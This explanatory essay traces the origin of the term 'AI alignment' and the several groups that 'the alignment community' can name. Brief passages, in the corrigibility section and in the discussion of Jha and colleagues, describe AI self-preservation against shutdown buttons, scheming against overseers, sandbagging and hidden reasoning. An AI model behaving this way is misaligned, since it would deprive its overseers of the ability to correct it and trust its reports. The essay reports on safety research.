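# What "the alignment community" refers to, and whether the phrase hides differences among researchers

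## Where the word "alignment" and the people around it came from

"The alignment community" is a loose name for the people who work on AI alignment, fund it or write about it. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers or users intend or, as some writers use the term, good aims. In 2015 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the website Edge the example of a household robot that learns when its owner wants coffee by watching them make it in the morning. A robot that simply made as many cups of coffee as possible would be misaligned.

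Even a short definition of alignment can be read in several ways. In *Value Alignment*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Wanheng Hu (2026) described the problem as designing AI agents that do what we really want, then pointed out that this could mean what we intend, what we prefer, what would be in our interest, or what is morally right.

AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI. Alignment is one part of it, alongside testing, the prevention of misuse, and policy. A founding research director of the British government's AI institute recalls, in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, that "AI safety" caught on around 2015 among people worried about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They wanted their subject to look respectable, and it helped that the term also covered preventing self-driving car crashes. "AI alignment" came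 into use at about the same time for the narrower worry about a superintelligent system pursuing its own goals. The usage has since partly flipped. A researcher recently told the same writer, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". AI ethics, the study of bias, fairness and accountability in AI, developed almost entirely separately from both.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

The worry is much older than the word "alignment". Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace it to the mid-twentieth century and to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine able to improve itself could become far more intelligent than any human. The first name a group of researchers organised around was "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used it for an AI with benevolent goals and tried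 to describe the design that would produce one. The year before, Yudkowsky had helped to start the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute kept using the term "Friendly AI" for more than a decade. Other writers spoke of "the control problem".

The phrase "value alignment" also appeared early, in Shapiro and Schachter's *User-agent value alignment* (2002). They took the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party delegates a task to another whose values differ from its own, and applied it to a person delegating to a machine. Few people cited the paper, and nobody has shown that it influenced later work.

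The name changed in the last months of 2014, and accounts of the change conflict. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, write that their 2014 paper on corrigibility also introduced the term "AI alignment problem". They make this claim in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

That paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), has a narrower subject, which is how to build an AI that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. It calls such an AI corrigible. The test case is an AI that maximises a score and has a shutdown button. If shutting down earns too low a score, the AI does better by keeping people away from the button, and if it earns too high a score, the AI does better by getting somebody to press it, perhaps by deliberately behaving alarmingly. A correction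 term can balance the two outcomes, but then the AI will not give up even the smallest amount of score to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button too. The researchers found no solution that met all their conditions.

The paper's text gives little support for the credit. The version in the January 2015 workshop proceedings uses "aligned" twice, both times as an ordinary adjective, and never uses "alignment problem". MIRI's publicity did not use the new term either. The institute's post announcing the paper on 18 October 2014, *New paper* (2014), called corrigibility "a new problem area in Friendly AI research".

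*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), another MIRI document, has a better claim to be the source of the term. It explicitly defines a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals as "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", and uses "alignment" on its own for the subject. MIRI released this research agenda on 23 December 2014, with a post called *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In the discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined* on LessWrong, a site for essays on reasoning and AI risk, Rob Bensinger of MIRI reports that drafts of the agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. It would therefore be surprising if an October draft of the corrigibility paper used the new term.

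Where MIRI got the word is less certain. Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested it to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it in public. Russell did write of "the value alignment problem" in an essay that November, a month before the agenda came out, and Arbital's *AI alignment*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of the subject, credits Russell with coining that longer phrase. But another participant in the LessWrong discussion asked Russell about this at an event, and Russell denied having coined the name of the problem. The two reports can both be right if Russell supplied "value alignment" and MIRI shortened it to "alignment", or if Russell thought the question was about the idea rather than the phrase. On the present evidence, it is most likely that the word passed between Russell and MIRI in the autumn of 2014, Russell published it first, and MIRI made it the name of a field.

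MIRI's staff deliberately dropped "value" from "value alignment". They felt that "Friendly AI" had made the whole problem sound like a matter of giving a machine the right values, and that "value alignment" risked the same misunderstanding. They also wanted the research to cover how to build a machine that reliably pursues any goal at all. The Arbital entry compares the task to pointing a rocket and offers "AI alignment theory" as a term for the whole research field, including arguments over how fast an AI might gain in ability. So the word referred to a body of research, and by extension the people doing it, almost from the start.

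In the LessWrong thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the researcher who writes as davidad traces how the term spread. Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. Paul Christiano, then a young machine learning theorist, used it in 2016 while still preferring "AI control", and renamed his blog to match within the next two years. In April 2018 Rohin Shah started a newsletter with "alignment" in its title, and that July the Alignment Forum opened. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* brought the phrase to general readers in October 2020. Russell went back to speaking of control. Davidad concludes that nearly every current use of "AI alignment", including at OpenAI and DeepMind, descends at least partly from MIRI. This is one participant's account, but the dates support it. Another poster in the thread had seen only people from the rationalist community, the movement around LessWrong,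 prefer "alignment" to "safety", and asked whether anyone else did.

### How the people gathered

LessWrong started in 2009. Yudkowsky had been writing long series of posts on reasoning and AI for another blog, and the new site let readers post and argue as well. MIRI found donors and recruits there. In Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute, which worked on many of the same questions as MIRI and had close ties to it. *Corrigibility*, for example, had four authors, three from MIRI and one, Stuart Armstrong, from Bostrom's institute.

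Much of the money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its biggest backer of AI safety has been Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. In one tally of safety papers, Open Philanthropy appeared in the funding acknowledgments of 120, while the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appeared in 10.

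Universities and companies began working on alignment in the mid-2010s. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, which gave doctoral students a conventional academic route into the subject. OpenAI and DeepMind, two companies trying to build general-purpose AI, set up safety teams, and in 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a developer that presents safety as its purpose. The Alignment Forum gave researchers in all these places somewhere to post unfinished work. It used the same software as LessWrong and had many of the same readers.

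Governments got involved later. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the United States and other countries followed with their own. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in 2025, reflecting how politically awkward the word "safety" had become. Training programmes developed over the same period. In MATS, one of the best known, newcomers work under an experienced researcher for a few months, and many go on to jobs at the companies and institutes.

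In 2023 MIRI, the oldest of these organisations, moved its main effort from alignment research to warning policymakers and the public. Soares now argues for a worldwide ban on advanced AI research. Such a ban would halt the projects that the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic exist to make safer.

### What they work on

The research MIRI described in 2014 is now called agent foundations, and it consists of mathematical and philosophical work on what goals and agency are. Soares and Fallenstein explained the motive with an example from chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player as a search through the tree of possible moves. No machine could carry out the full search, but later programmers knew from the description what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted something similar for general intelligence before anyone built it, because they thought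 the theory should come first when mistakes can kill people. One of their open problems is how a program that will in fact take only one action should reason about what would happen if it took another.

Prosaic alignment starts from the opposite assumption. It is Christiano's term for work on aligning AI built with existing machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. The best-known method it has produced is learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and further training then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

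This technique led more researchers to use the word "alignment". GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT, could translate "apple" into French, but it did not follow instructions. A user had to type a list of fruits with their translations and let the model continue the pattern. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the second post by the former British institute director, describes how the technique turned GPT-3's successors into products that anyone could use. Problems that mainstream AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to their work "almost overnight", and many of them began using "alignment" to mean roughly getting language models to do what we want. Until then, by the same account, people had often used the word for the community worried about existential risk, or for any technical work meant to keep AI from destroying humanity. These older uses continued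 alongside the new one.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing by examining its internal activity. One hope is that they could catch a model that behaves well only while it is being tested. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, such as whether it can break into a computer network or will deceive its operators under pressure. Companies and government institutes run them before and after release. Policy work covers draft laws, companies' safety commitments, standards and international agreements. Much of it requires no machine learning, and people differ on whether those who do it belong to the *alignment* community or only to the AI safety community.

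### How many people there are

The best available estimate, from 2025, puts the field's size at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people at half time count as one). Roughly 600 do technical AI safety research and 500 do non-technical work such as policy. The same method gave about 400 for 2022, with 300 technical and 100 non-technical, so the technical side doubled in three years while the non-technical side grew fivefold.

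The figure covers AI safety as a whole, so it is too high as a count of people who work on alignment in the strict sense. It is also a sum over organisations, so it will tend to miss academics who work on safety from ordinary university departments, and there seem to be a great many of them. A count of safety papers found nine for 2019, five of them with a known safety organisation or funder behind them. For 2026 it found 954, and only 150 had such a connection. Most of the growth in published research now comes from people whom a list of safety organisations would leave out, and some of them may never have thought of themselves as part of a community.

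In the autumn of 2014, only a handful of researchers at MIRI, plus Russell and a few correspondents, used the word "alignment" in its present sense. Today it covers a logician working on decision theory, an engineer paid by Anthropic to make the next Claude model follow instructions, a civil servant who tests that model for the British government, and a campaigner who wants nobody to build it. They differ in training and employer, and they disagree about whether such models should be built at all, so it is unclear which of them a writer means by "the alignment community".

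## What writers mean when they say "the alignment community"

Few writers who mention "the alignment community" or "the AI safety community" say whom they mean, and most use the two phrases for much the same people. When the research group CaML announced a set of opinion polls in 2026, it said that people it had talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stood. They may have misjudged one another's opinions, but they may also have had different people in mind.

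Posts, papers and news articles, mostly from 2025 and 2026, use the phrase in at least five ways. A writer may mean people who do a certain job, people who know one another and read the same websites, people who hold certain beliefs about AI risk, people funded by the same few sources, or a body that makes plans and acts on them. Many people fit all five descriptions, and a writer who has only them in mind will not notice that the phrase is ambiguous. The ambiguity causes problems when the people in question fit only some of the descriptions.

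### Five groups under one name

In its narrowest use, the phrase means people whose job is alignment. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?* uses it this way: "If alignment is not solvable, then the alignment community is not viable." That is plausible for researchers who are trying to solve alignment, but not for people campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, who would have more to do if the problem had no solution.

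Two people who work on AI safety make the same separation. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, a short LessWrong post from June, say it is a mistake to assume that "a large fraction of the AI safety community works on alignment". By their own account neither of them does. They belong to the wider circle but fail the job test. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, is closer to the reverse case. Most people would count interpretability as alignment work. But Saphra, explaining in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* how academics used to see researchers worried about existential risk, compared them to someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Insiders do not usually talk that way. (Transformer is a news site that covers AI.)

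Other writers use the phrase to mean a social circle. In March 2025 Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, published *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* on LessWrong. It opens with the question "What are your timelines?", which asks how soon a person expects human-level AI. Casper says the question "constantly reverberates around the AI safety community". People pick up that habit from friends and forums more than from their jobs. Critics outside the circle often mean the same thing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, an academic paper from August 2026, quotes an earlier complaint by Ahmed and colleagues that this community's proposals have "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and ignore work from other disciplines.

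A social circle can include its own critics. LessWrong readers described Ben Landau-Taylor's *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* as an outsider's account, but also pointed out that he had been around the rationalist community for some time. Both descriptions are fair, since he knows the community socially but doesn't share its opinions.

Most outsiders probably define the community by its members' beliefs. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to answer critics who say the company's work will destroy the world. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Peter Barnett who co-wrote *PSA*.) They complained that there was "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". In that passage, the community is the people who think AI could kill everyone.

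Taken literally, a test of belief includes people nobody would call alignment researchers, such as the 112 British lawmakers who, according to the campaign group ControlAI, have backed its campaign on extinction risk from superintelligence. It also excludes people who work on the problem every day. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) ask how to make AI systems act and speak appropriately in as many situations as possible. Eleven of the fourteen authors work at Google DeepMind, yet the paper concludes that "alignment" is not a very useful way to think about governing AI, because it suggests that a society needs a shared goal. The authors think societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts between people who want different things.

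Researchers' beliefs can also change while their jobs stay the same. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. If membership required a figure above 10%, Dalrymple would have left the community that month while keeping the same job. The same article reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso did leave a safety job, having decided that current methods would be enough and that more speculative alignment work had "no point".

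The fourth use defines the community by its funding. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, a LessWrong post from February, Gabriel Alfour (2026), who designed ControlAI's campaign, describes "a large amount of funding, talent and attention in the community" and complains about where it goes. Investors who worry about extinction can put money into Anthropic, engineers can join an AI company's safety department, and philanthropists can pay for tests and think tanks. Alfour says hardly any of this goes toward telling politicians plainly that AI might kill everyone. Alfour shares the community's central fear and posts on its main website, but says potential funders kept asking why they should not support something "less problematic" instead.

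Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* separates the social circle that grew from Yudkowsky and LessWrong from Open Philanthropy's funding network. The distinction is useful because grants reach people whom no other definition would include. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. If the community is defined by funding, it included engineers whose job was to make OpenAI's models more capable.

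Finally, some writers treat the community as an organisation with aims and resources. Ngo writes of "the alignment community's plan". A LessWrong reply, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* (2026), imagines a world where three companies control advanced AI research and the community has "three main tasks": to steer the research, keep the companies from racing, and make sure the benefits spread widely. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) blames "a technical, existential-risk-focused community" for sounding the alarm before it had built a broad coalition. The article identifies members by their beliefs and holds them responsible as a group for a choice of tactics.

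If such a body exists, its decision-makers must include people like Holden Karnofsky, who started Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety but would not appear on a list of alignment researchers. That list would include an academic who publishes one safety paper a year, though the academic would have no part in any plan. A commenter on Landau-Taylor's essay doubted that there is a shared plan, arguing that more people are taking notice of AI every year and that it would be odd if their reactions added up to "a singular safety plan".

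### The "Reframing" exchange

The replies to Casper's post show two people discovering that they mean different groups.

Casper argues that safety depends mainly on institutions. Getting an AI to do what its operators intend is enough only if the operators are reliably benevolent and responsible and the combined effects of many systems don't cause a catastrophe. Casper compares AI to nuclear technology. Engineers have more or less solved "nuclear alignment", since reactors reliably produce power when their owners want it and bombs reliably destroy cities, but the world is still in danger of nuclear war for reasons that have nothing to do with engineering. Casper therefore wants the AI safety community to focus on building up governments' abilities, making companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

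Casper also explains in the post why the community has not done so. He grants that it is "diverse and discordant" but says it has always been full of people trained to solve well-posed technical problems. AI companies also have an interest in describing the danger as a technical problem they can fix.

Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment, did not recognise the description. Byrnes often writes about the non-technical problems too, as do Nate Soares and practically every other alignment researcher Byrnes could think of. "Who specifically do you imagine that you're arguing against here?" Byrnes asked, then suggested Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and jokingly offered to throw him out of the "AI safety community". Amodei runs a company with one of the largest alignment teams in the world, so the joke shows how loose the community's boundary is.

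Casper answered that the point was about conduct and not words. "Large portions" of the community act as if technical alignment were enough, including "most people working on scalable alignment, interp, and deception". ("Interp" is short for interpretability, and scalable alignment is the search for methods that keep working as AI gets more capable.)

Byrnes then noticed that the "AI safety community" seemed to be "a pretty different group of people from your perspective than from mine". Byrnes's version included Yudkowsky, Christiano and Karnofsky, the staff of Open Philanthropy and of the British government's AI institute, people who call themselves rationalists or effective altruists, and everyone at Anthropic or DeepMind with "alignment" in their job title. A belief that nearly all of these people reject could hardly be typical of the community. The community's work also went beyond technical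 research, since MIRI had moved from it to governance, and Byrnes guessed that 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser, sent about as many people into governance and outreach as into technical work. It would be circular to define the community as the people who do technical alignment and then point out that they do technical alignment.

Casper then replied that the post was for a narrower group, "the frontier companies and allies", and that their focus on alignment was out of proportion to its usefulness. Another commenter, who does technical safety research, agreed with Casper's general view of the problem and gave almost all their donations to AI governance. They did technical work because they were better at it. They thought, without much confidence, that most technical safety researchers around San Francisco were in a similar position.

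The 2025 estimate of the field's size offers a rough check on Casper's description. It put nearly half of the field in non-technical work, so the field as a whole was not neglecting that work when Casper wrote. The description would have fitted much better three years earlier, when the share was only a quarter. The estimate probably misses many academics, and if most of them do technical research, the balance still favors Casper's description. But Byrnes has the stronger argument about the community as a whole. Casper is right that the researchers named in the end do technical work, but this is true by definition. It reveals little about what they think is sufficient, which can be very different from what they work on, as the commenter who donates to governance shows.

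Casper and Byrnes would disagree about AI even if they agreed on who belongs to the community. Casper thinks it more likely than not that alignment methods are already good enough. Byrnes thinks that superintelligence will probably cause human extinction, and that avoiding this means either never building it or finding much better methods and getting people to use them. He compares finding the methods and getting them used to biological safety, where one group has to invent better laboratory containment while another persuades laboratories to adopt it. Much of their argument was about who belongs to the community, which left less room to discuss this disagreement.

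### How a claim slides from one group to another

Byrnes's charge of circularity applies to a common mistake. A writer notices something about one group, calls that group "the community", and draws a conclusion about other people also called that, and each step looks reasonable because the term stays the same.

Writers can easily confuse a community's money with its membership. In October 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark divided people who "self-identify as members of the AI safety community" into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who do not want a race at all. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted Tegmark and concluded with dismay that "the bulk of EA" was in the racing camp, then retreated to the claim that at least "the vast majority of money, power and influence" was. The two claims need different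 evidence, because one foundation can hold most of a movement's money, and its grants do not show what several thousand ordinary members want.

The complaint in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* has a similar weakness, because the paper uses Ahmed and colleagues' description of one community's proposals to criticise alignment research in general. Most recent safety papers come from outside the known safety organisations and funders, so even an accurate description of that old network could be wrong about most of the research. Leibo and colleagues draw heavily on political theory and social science, the fields whose absence the paper criticises.

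Byrnes's evidence also has a gap. He cites the views of Yudkowsky and Karnofsky and how Open Philanthropy divides its grants, which are facts about prominent people and organisations, but Casper was talking about what large numbers of researchers do. A foundation can split its budget evenly between technical work and policy even if most of the technical researchers it funds never think about policy.

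Writers often name a smaller group when somebody objects. Casper narrowed "large portions" of the community to the frontier companies and their allies. Alfour first described a force that had been at work in the community for a decade and, after a critic called the charge unfair, described "a cluster of orgs" that avoid talking about extinction, with government AI institutes and testing organisations as the main examples. In the original title of *PSA*, Nguyen and Barnett claimed that almost nobody was working on alignment. After complaints, they changed it to say that almost nobody was *directly* working on *superintelligent* alignment. In all three cases the narrower claim was easier to check and at least as interesting, and the writers could have made it at the start.

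### When the phrase hides an important difference

Every name for a large group is loose, and most of the time it does no harm. "The alignment community" hides an important difference only when three conditions hold together:

1. Subgroups disagree on the very point that the writer asserts or, if the claim is about what people do, it is true of some subgroups and false of others.
2. A reader would not guess this.
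3. Knowing it would change a conclusion the reader draws, such as whom to fund, whom to believe or whom to blame.

The first condition excludes disagreements unrelated to the claim. Researchers who disagree about banning superintelligence may still agree that models sometimes deceive their testers, and a writer who reports that agreement need not mention the dispute over a ban. The second depends on the audience. Regular readers of LessWrong know that MIRI and Anthropic want different things, so a sentence that is fine there may mislead a minister reading it in a briefing. The third depends on what the reader is deciding, and it excludes real differences that wouldn't affect anyone's decision.

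Casper's remark about timelines uses the phrase harmlessly. Casper says only that people in the community keep asking when human-level AI will arrive. Policy staff, engineers and donors all ask this, though people in the community give very different answers. A claim that the community expects human-level AI within five years would have needed much closer scrutiny.

The phrase could do harm by misleading an official who hears that the alignment community is working out how to control superintelligent AI. Nguyen and Barnett wrote their post after talking to someone who assumed that a large fraction of safety researchers were working on the problem directly. Their list of those who do is very short: the Alignment Research Center, founded by Christiano; probably Sequent, an organisation that had announced itself the day before; parts of Google DeepMind; and scattered individuals. Most other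 safety researchers test what models can do, assess risks, work on policy or build demonstrations. One critic in the replies to *PSA* thought the list far too strict and put the number doing direct alignment work at "a few hundred people", including those who work on today's models.

Even if a few hundred people work on superintelligence, that is well short of the roughly 1,100 in the whole field. An official who thinks they all do has less reason to fund more research, or to slow the AI companies down, than one who knows that many work on other problems.

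## How the definition of alignment changes who is counted

Who belongs to the alignment community depends on what counts as alignment, and the people who publish on the subject disagree about that. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) start from the point that alignment is a relation between two things. Anyone who calls an AI aligned therefore has to specify what about the AI has to match, and what it has to match. The familiar argument over whose values an AI should have is about the second question, but they think researchers often disagree about the first as well.

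### Three concepts of alignment

Task reliability is the most everyday of their three concepts. In this sense, an AI is aligned if it does what people want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that it falls short of the best possible performance. The research is close to ordinary product engineering. Researchers get language models to follow instructions, get vision models to describe pictures accurately, or reduce "hallucinations", the false statements that language models make up. They align the model's measurable behaviour with its developers' intentions. Jha and colleagues don't think any particular fear motivates this work, though they allow that one could describe it as a worry about incompetence.

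Social judiciousness concerns AI's effects on society. An AI is misaligned in this sense if its outputs, in the settings where people use it, create or worsen undesirable social trends. Researchers in this tradition study biased facial recognition, predictive policing, misinformation, and recommender systems that may leave people addicted or polarised. They look at the model together with the institutions that use it, and judge both by an outside moral standard such as fairness or truthfulness. A recommender system that collects as many clicks as its designers hoped meets the standard of task reliability but may fail that of social judiciousness. The harm can come from skewed training data, or from powerful people using a system that works well. Most of this work is what other writers call AI ethics, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the people who do it don't always use the word "alignment".

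Their last concept, takeover avoidance, is about AI that does not exist yet. Under this concept, a superintelligent system can have any goal that does not lead it to take control from people. The fear is that a system with a bad goal would hide it until nobody could interfere. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so Jha and colleagues conclude that researchers who put other work first must find one implausible, which is a disagreement about facts rather than values.

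In 2018, Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with a person if it is *trying* to do what that person wants. A well-meaning but clumsy assistant fits this definition despite being unreliable, which shows how far takeover avoidance can be from task reliability.

Different people count as alignment researchers under each definition. An engineer who makes a customer service bot more accurate counts only if alignment means task reliability. A sociologist who studies predictive policing counts only if it means social judiciousness, and a mathematician at MIRI who has never trained a model counts only if it means takeover avoidance.

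### When progress in one sense is a setback in another

Jha and colleagues go further and argue that the three concepts compete. Suppose a company finds a way to make its language model hallucinate less. This is plain progress on task reliability. Many researchers concerned with social judiciousness would also welcome it, because the model will probably repeat less of the misinformation in its training data. Somebody who fears a takeover has reason to hesitate, because a model that makes fewer mistakes about the world is more competent and may also have more accurate information about its own situation, including whether somebody is testing it. If the model has bad goals, it could use that information to scheme against its overseers or to "sandbag", which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. On this view, the improvement could make things worse unless the company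 adds specific safeguards.

They argue for this trade-off but do not measure it. They leave it to future experiments to find out how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase the abilities a scheming model would need. The answer probably depends on the method. A model can hallucinate less because it knows more, or because it has learned to admit when it does not know. Only the first clearly makes it more capable, and a model that readily admits ignorance might be easier to oversee.

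A better example concerns the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. A developer may train a model so that this reasoning never offends users or looks undesirable. Task reliability improves because the developer gets what it wanted. But Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 warning from Baker and colleagues that such training can cause a model to hide its intent, so the bad behaviour may continue where overseers can no longer see it.

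Jha and colleagues concede that the three kinds of work can help one another. Filtering a model's training data, for instance, may reduce both social harms and the risk of a takeover without making the model much less useful. But they reject the general claim, which critics could make, that the three usually help one another and rarely conflict. They reject it because nobody has argued for it properly and because even a widely supported measure such as outside testing can go wrong. For example, a regulator might order an audit for demographic bias when the real worry was that a model could copy itself without human help.

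This is a good reason to use clear language, but the two audits do not conflict, and a regulator with enough money could order both. Jha and colleagues also argue that if one measure can help alignment in one sense and damage it in another, no single idea of alignment can cover both. That seems too strong. A drug can help the heart and harm the kidneys, and doctors still use the word "health" for what they are trying to protect. The examples do support the more modest conclusion that a person can work full-time on alignment in one sense and contribute nothing to it, or set it back, in another. This makes it harder to count who works on alignment.

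Jha and colleagues make five recommendations:

1. Keep policy goals apart from scientific ones. "Gradual disempowerment", the fear that people will slowly lose control of society to AI, names an outcome to avoid but does not tell a researcher which property of a model to change. One researcher with this fear might train models to push back against users' delusions. Another might train them not to, because a company whose models can overrule users has too much power.
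2. Be open about differences of method. Research on takeover involves a lot of speculation, but any claim about how AI will affect society involves some.
3. Name the system to be aligned and the standard it has to meet. Conferences should also have separate submission tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment.
4. Use qualified terms for what an experiment measures. "Preference alignment", for example, could describe tests of whether a current model has something like preferences and whether they are good ones. Readers can then argue separately about what the result means for superintelligence.
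5. Tell policymakers that the word has several meanings. The EU's AI Act contains the phrase "alignment with human intent", but its provisions on audits don't distinguish between kinds of alignment.

The paper's abstract lists a slightly different set of five recommendations, without the one about conferences. That one would be the most useful for counting researchers, because they would classify themselves each time they submitted a paper. Jha and colleagues offer it cautiously. They don't claim that their three concepts are the only ones, and they don't want to make them permanent.

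### Aiming an AI and choosing its goals

*"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, makes another distinction that cuts across these three concepts, between "aimability" and "goalcraft". An aimable AI does what its developer, owner or user intends, whether that is good or bad. Goalcraft is the study of which goals would lead to the best outcomes. The post compares using one name for both to putting the engineers who design car engines in the same field as the programmers who write navigation software, and calling the result "Gud Car Studies".

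The author asked Twitter users whether "alignment" meant aimability or goalcraft and found them about evenly split. This is weak evidence about researchers, since anybody could answer and the post has no figures. The author's observation that almost all technical alignment work is about aimability matters more here. If that is right, nearly every technical alignment researcher belongs to the community when alignment means aimability, but hardly any do when it means goalcraft. A community defined by goalcraft would consist mostly of moral philosophers, political theorists and people in AI ethics.

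The author considers this gap dangerous. Newcomers work on aimability because they can quickly improve a metric and publish a paper, and meanwhile others may decide what the most powerful AI systems are for. MIRI's staff had nearly the opposite worry when they dropped "value" from "value alignment".

The two tasks are harder to separate than engines and navigation. The author's model of good goalcraft is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. To build such an AI, engineers would have to aim it at a goal that nobody has written down and that the AI must partly work out for itself.

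### Today's products and superintelligence

plex, in *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a LessWrong post, divides the field by how capable the AI is. Product alignment is plex's name for production alignment, which means making the models that companies sell today behave as intended. plex argues that progress in making Claude, Anthropic's model, friendly is not progress in making superintelligence safe to build, and that solving the first problem would not guarantee a good future.

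plex also appeals to history, writing that people coined the term for the technical problem of building minds that could go on to become far more capable than humans. The record supports this fairly well, since MIRI's 2014 agenda was about smarter-than-human systems. But later users of a word don't have to stick to its first meaning, and the many engineers who learned "alignment" as a name for training chatbots are not making a mistake.

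One commenter on the post complained that plex's slogan gives readers no reason to believe it, and suggested saying that local alignment is not *asymptotic* alignment. These terms hint at a reason, which is that a method may work locally, on models about as capable as today's, and fail as capability keeps growing. The commenter did not think asymptotic alignment would require a formal proof. But a system that had it should expect that it or a successor could one day supply a proof, and people would need some way to check that this expectation was justified. In a note added to the post, plex agreed that the new terms were crisper and more cooperative, though less catchy.

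### Motives and results

These definitions classify work by its subject rather than by researchers' reasons for doing it, which are often mixed. Richard Ngo, who has since argued that "alignment research" has lost its meaning, once tried to define it by the qualities of the research, favouring work that is principled, robust and likely to generalise. A commenter preferred to count research as alignment research if its main goal is to make AI aligned. Ngo objected that many interpretability researchers simply want to understand how neural networks work, and that many people in agent foundations want to understand agency. The community expects their results to help alignment more than they help capabilities research, but that is not the researchers' own goal. The commenter's definition therefore excludes them, while including an engineer at Anthropic who trains a more powerful model so that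 colleagues can study it.

Ngo's main example was Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher. Ngo thinks Olah has done more than almost anyone to benefit alignment, yet somebody who had read all of Olah's papers would not know whether the commenter's definition included him. The commenter was content to classify work done out of curiosity as basic science, rather than as alignment or capabilities research. Ngo replied that grants would then go only to people who expressed the right beliefs. The commenter did not want that, and agreed that grant-makers should judge a proposal by its likely usefulness. So the two were partly defining the term for different purposes. The commenter wanted to urge people towards more useful work, while Ngo was thinking about who would get money, mentors and invitations to workshops.

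Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with Ngo about the example. Habryka finds Olah's work interesting but "close to irrelevant" to alignment, about as relevant as the work of a top capabilities researcher. His list of relevant work included Bostrom's and the blog posts of Karnofsky, a grant-maker. The same discussion produced a definition of alignment research that might exclude one of the field's most admired contributors.

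### The dispute over *PSA*

Nguyen and Barnett used one of these definitions to make a count in *PSA*, published on 12 June 2026. They had written the post very quickly and soon decided that its original title was "unnecessarily provocative". They granted that much, perhaps all, of the rest of the safety community's work also aims at a future in which superintelligent AI is aligned, only less directly, so the new title includes the words "directly" and "superintelligent". They did not change the list of organisations because they had no strong opinion about exactly where to draw the line.

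The list is tentative and ends with a pair of question marks. It includes Google DeepMind only for agent foundations and some of its work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides which was more convincing. The list excludes evaluations, policy work and control, which means preventing an AI from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Nguyen and Barnett were unsure about research into how misalignment arises, which they said "maybe should partially count". They did not say that people in these areas were making a mistake.

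Readers quickly proposed additions. One asked why MIRI was missing, since Rob Bensinger had said the same day that it still had a very small alignment research team. Others named CORAL, Geodesic Research, AE Studio, Softmax and Owain Evans's research group, in several cases because they worked there. These additions would lengthen the list without changing the post's point, as the reader who asked about MIRI acknowledged.

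The more serious objection concerned people who work on existing models. The critic who counted "a few hundred people" doing direct alignment work appears to be Paul Christiano, since another commenter attributes the point to him. Nguyen and Barnett list his Alignment Research Center first, so he was not complaining about being left out. But he was also an early advocate of prosaic alignment, a kind of work that the broader count treats as a success.

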